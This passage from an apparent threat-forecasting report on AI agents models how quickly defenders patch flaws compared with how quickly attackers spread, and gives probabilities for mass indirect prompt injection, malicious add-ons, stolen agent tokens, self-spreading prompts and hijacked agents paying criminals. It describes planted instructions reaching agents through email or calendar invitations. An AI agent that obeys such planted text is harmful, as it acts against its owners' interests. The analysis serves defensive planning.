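An invented example shows why equal improvements on both sides may not keep defenders safe. Suppose that attackers attract others at a rate of 3 a month and leave at a rate of 2, so *g* is 1. Defenders discover flaws at a rate of 2 and patch at a rate of 5, while 2 new flaws appear each month, so *m* − *v* is 3. Both conditions hold, because *g* is less than both the discovery rate and *m* − *v*. AI then triples the rates of attraction, discovery and patching. Now *g* is 9 − 2 = 7, which is still less than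 *m* − *v*, at 15 − 2 = 13, but more than the discovery rate of 6, so the defenders patch quickly enough but find the flaws too late.

This result depends on which rates AI changes. If attackers also exploited and left three times as fast, *g* would be only 3 and the defence would hold. But mass attackers may not leave at all, since those in Symantec's records kept using the same exploits for years. In another version of the model, attackers gradually lose interest in a flaw.

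For agents, the model best fits flaws in particular products, such as EchoLeak, which a provider can find and fix for everyone. It fits much less well with a language model's general tendency to follow planted instructions, because no patch removes that tendency.

### How well past forecasts did

AI has often progressed faster than forecasters expected. In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records of prediction) when an AI would reach a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The median date was about 2030 among experts and about 2035 among superforecasters. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025.

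Forecasts of new kinds of cybercrime have often been too early. Gartner's first date for a phone worm passed without one, and Hypponen warned about thefts from phones at least ten years too soon. After Microsoft blocked macros, Proofpoint's researchers correctly expected attackers to switch to another method, but their first guess about which one was wrong.

More general forecasts have done better. When the NCSC published *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* in January 2024, it said that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of attacks within two years. Ransomware gangs claimed many more victims in 2025, but nobody has shown how much of the increase was due to AI.

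The two records differ because AI companies compete to make their models more capable and sell more of them, while criminals change methods only when the new one pays better. Agents will therefore probably gain abilities and access faster than most people expect, but attacks on them may still arrive later than security companies expect. These corrections move the 40% estimate in opposite directions, and there is too little evidence to say which is larger.

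### Predictions to December 2028

The probabilities in this table, and in the paragraphs after it, are this report's own judgements.

| Deadline | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2027 | Mass malicious use of indirect prompt injection, as defined above | 15% |
| 5 December 2028 | The same | 40% |
| 31 December 2027 | A malicious skill, plug-in or MCP server first released in 2027 reaches at least 1,000 confirmed victims | 80% |
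| 31 December 2027 | Thieves use tokens stolen from a supplier of AI agents to take data from at least 100 organisations, in an attack that begins after 5 December 2026 | 60% |
| 5 December 2028 | A self-spreading prompt hijacks agents belonging to at least 1,000 owners outside a test | 15% |
| 5 December 2028 | Investigators trace at least $1 million in payments that hijacked agents made to criminals | 20% |
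| 5 December 2028 | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all make their general-purpose agents ask by default before sending anything to a new recipient after reading outside text | 20% |

Malicious add-ons and stolen tokens get the highest figures because criminals already use both, and neither requires fooling a model. Prompt injection gets a lower figure for the first year than for the second because the number of agents that can act without approval is still growing and sellers of a new toolkit need time to find customers.

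If mass use does come, there is about a 65% chance that most victims in the first documented case will run the agents themselves, as OpenClaw's users do, instead of using one that a provider hosts. Gerry could still be right about companies, since many of them build their own agents. There is about a 60% chance that the planted text will arrive mainly by email or calendar invitation. Criminals already know how to send both in bulk, whereas a poisoned web page works only if an agent visits it.

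A strict default introduced after mass attacks had begun would probably make attackers change methods quickly, as the macro block did. There is about an 80% chance that at least half of the groups security companies were tracking would change their main method within a year of the announcement. They would most likely switch to stolen tokens and malicious add-ons, because a limit on what agents do with outside text would affect neither.

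The figure for such a default is low because Maria would have to approve every reply to someone new, which is much of what she wanted the agent to handle. Gavish (2026), of Google's security staff, writes in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that indirect prompt injection isn't a problem engineers "solve" before moving on. Providers are more likely to keep adding partial defences than to find a single fix, which would leave the response lag without a clear end date.
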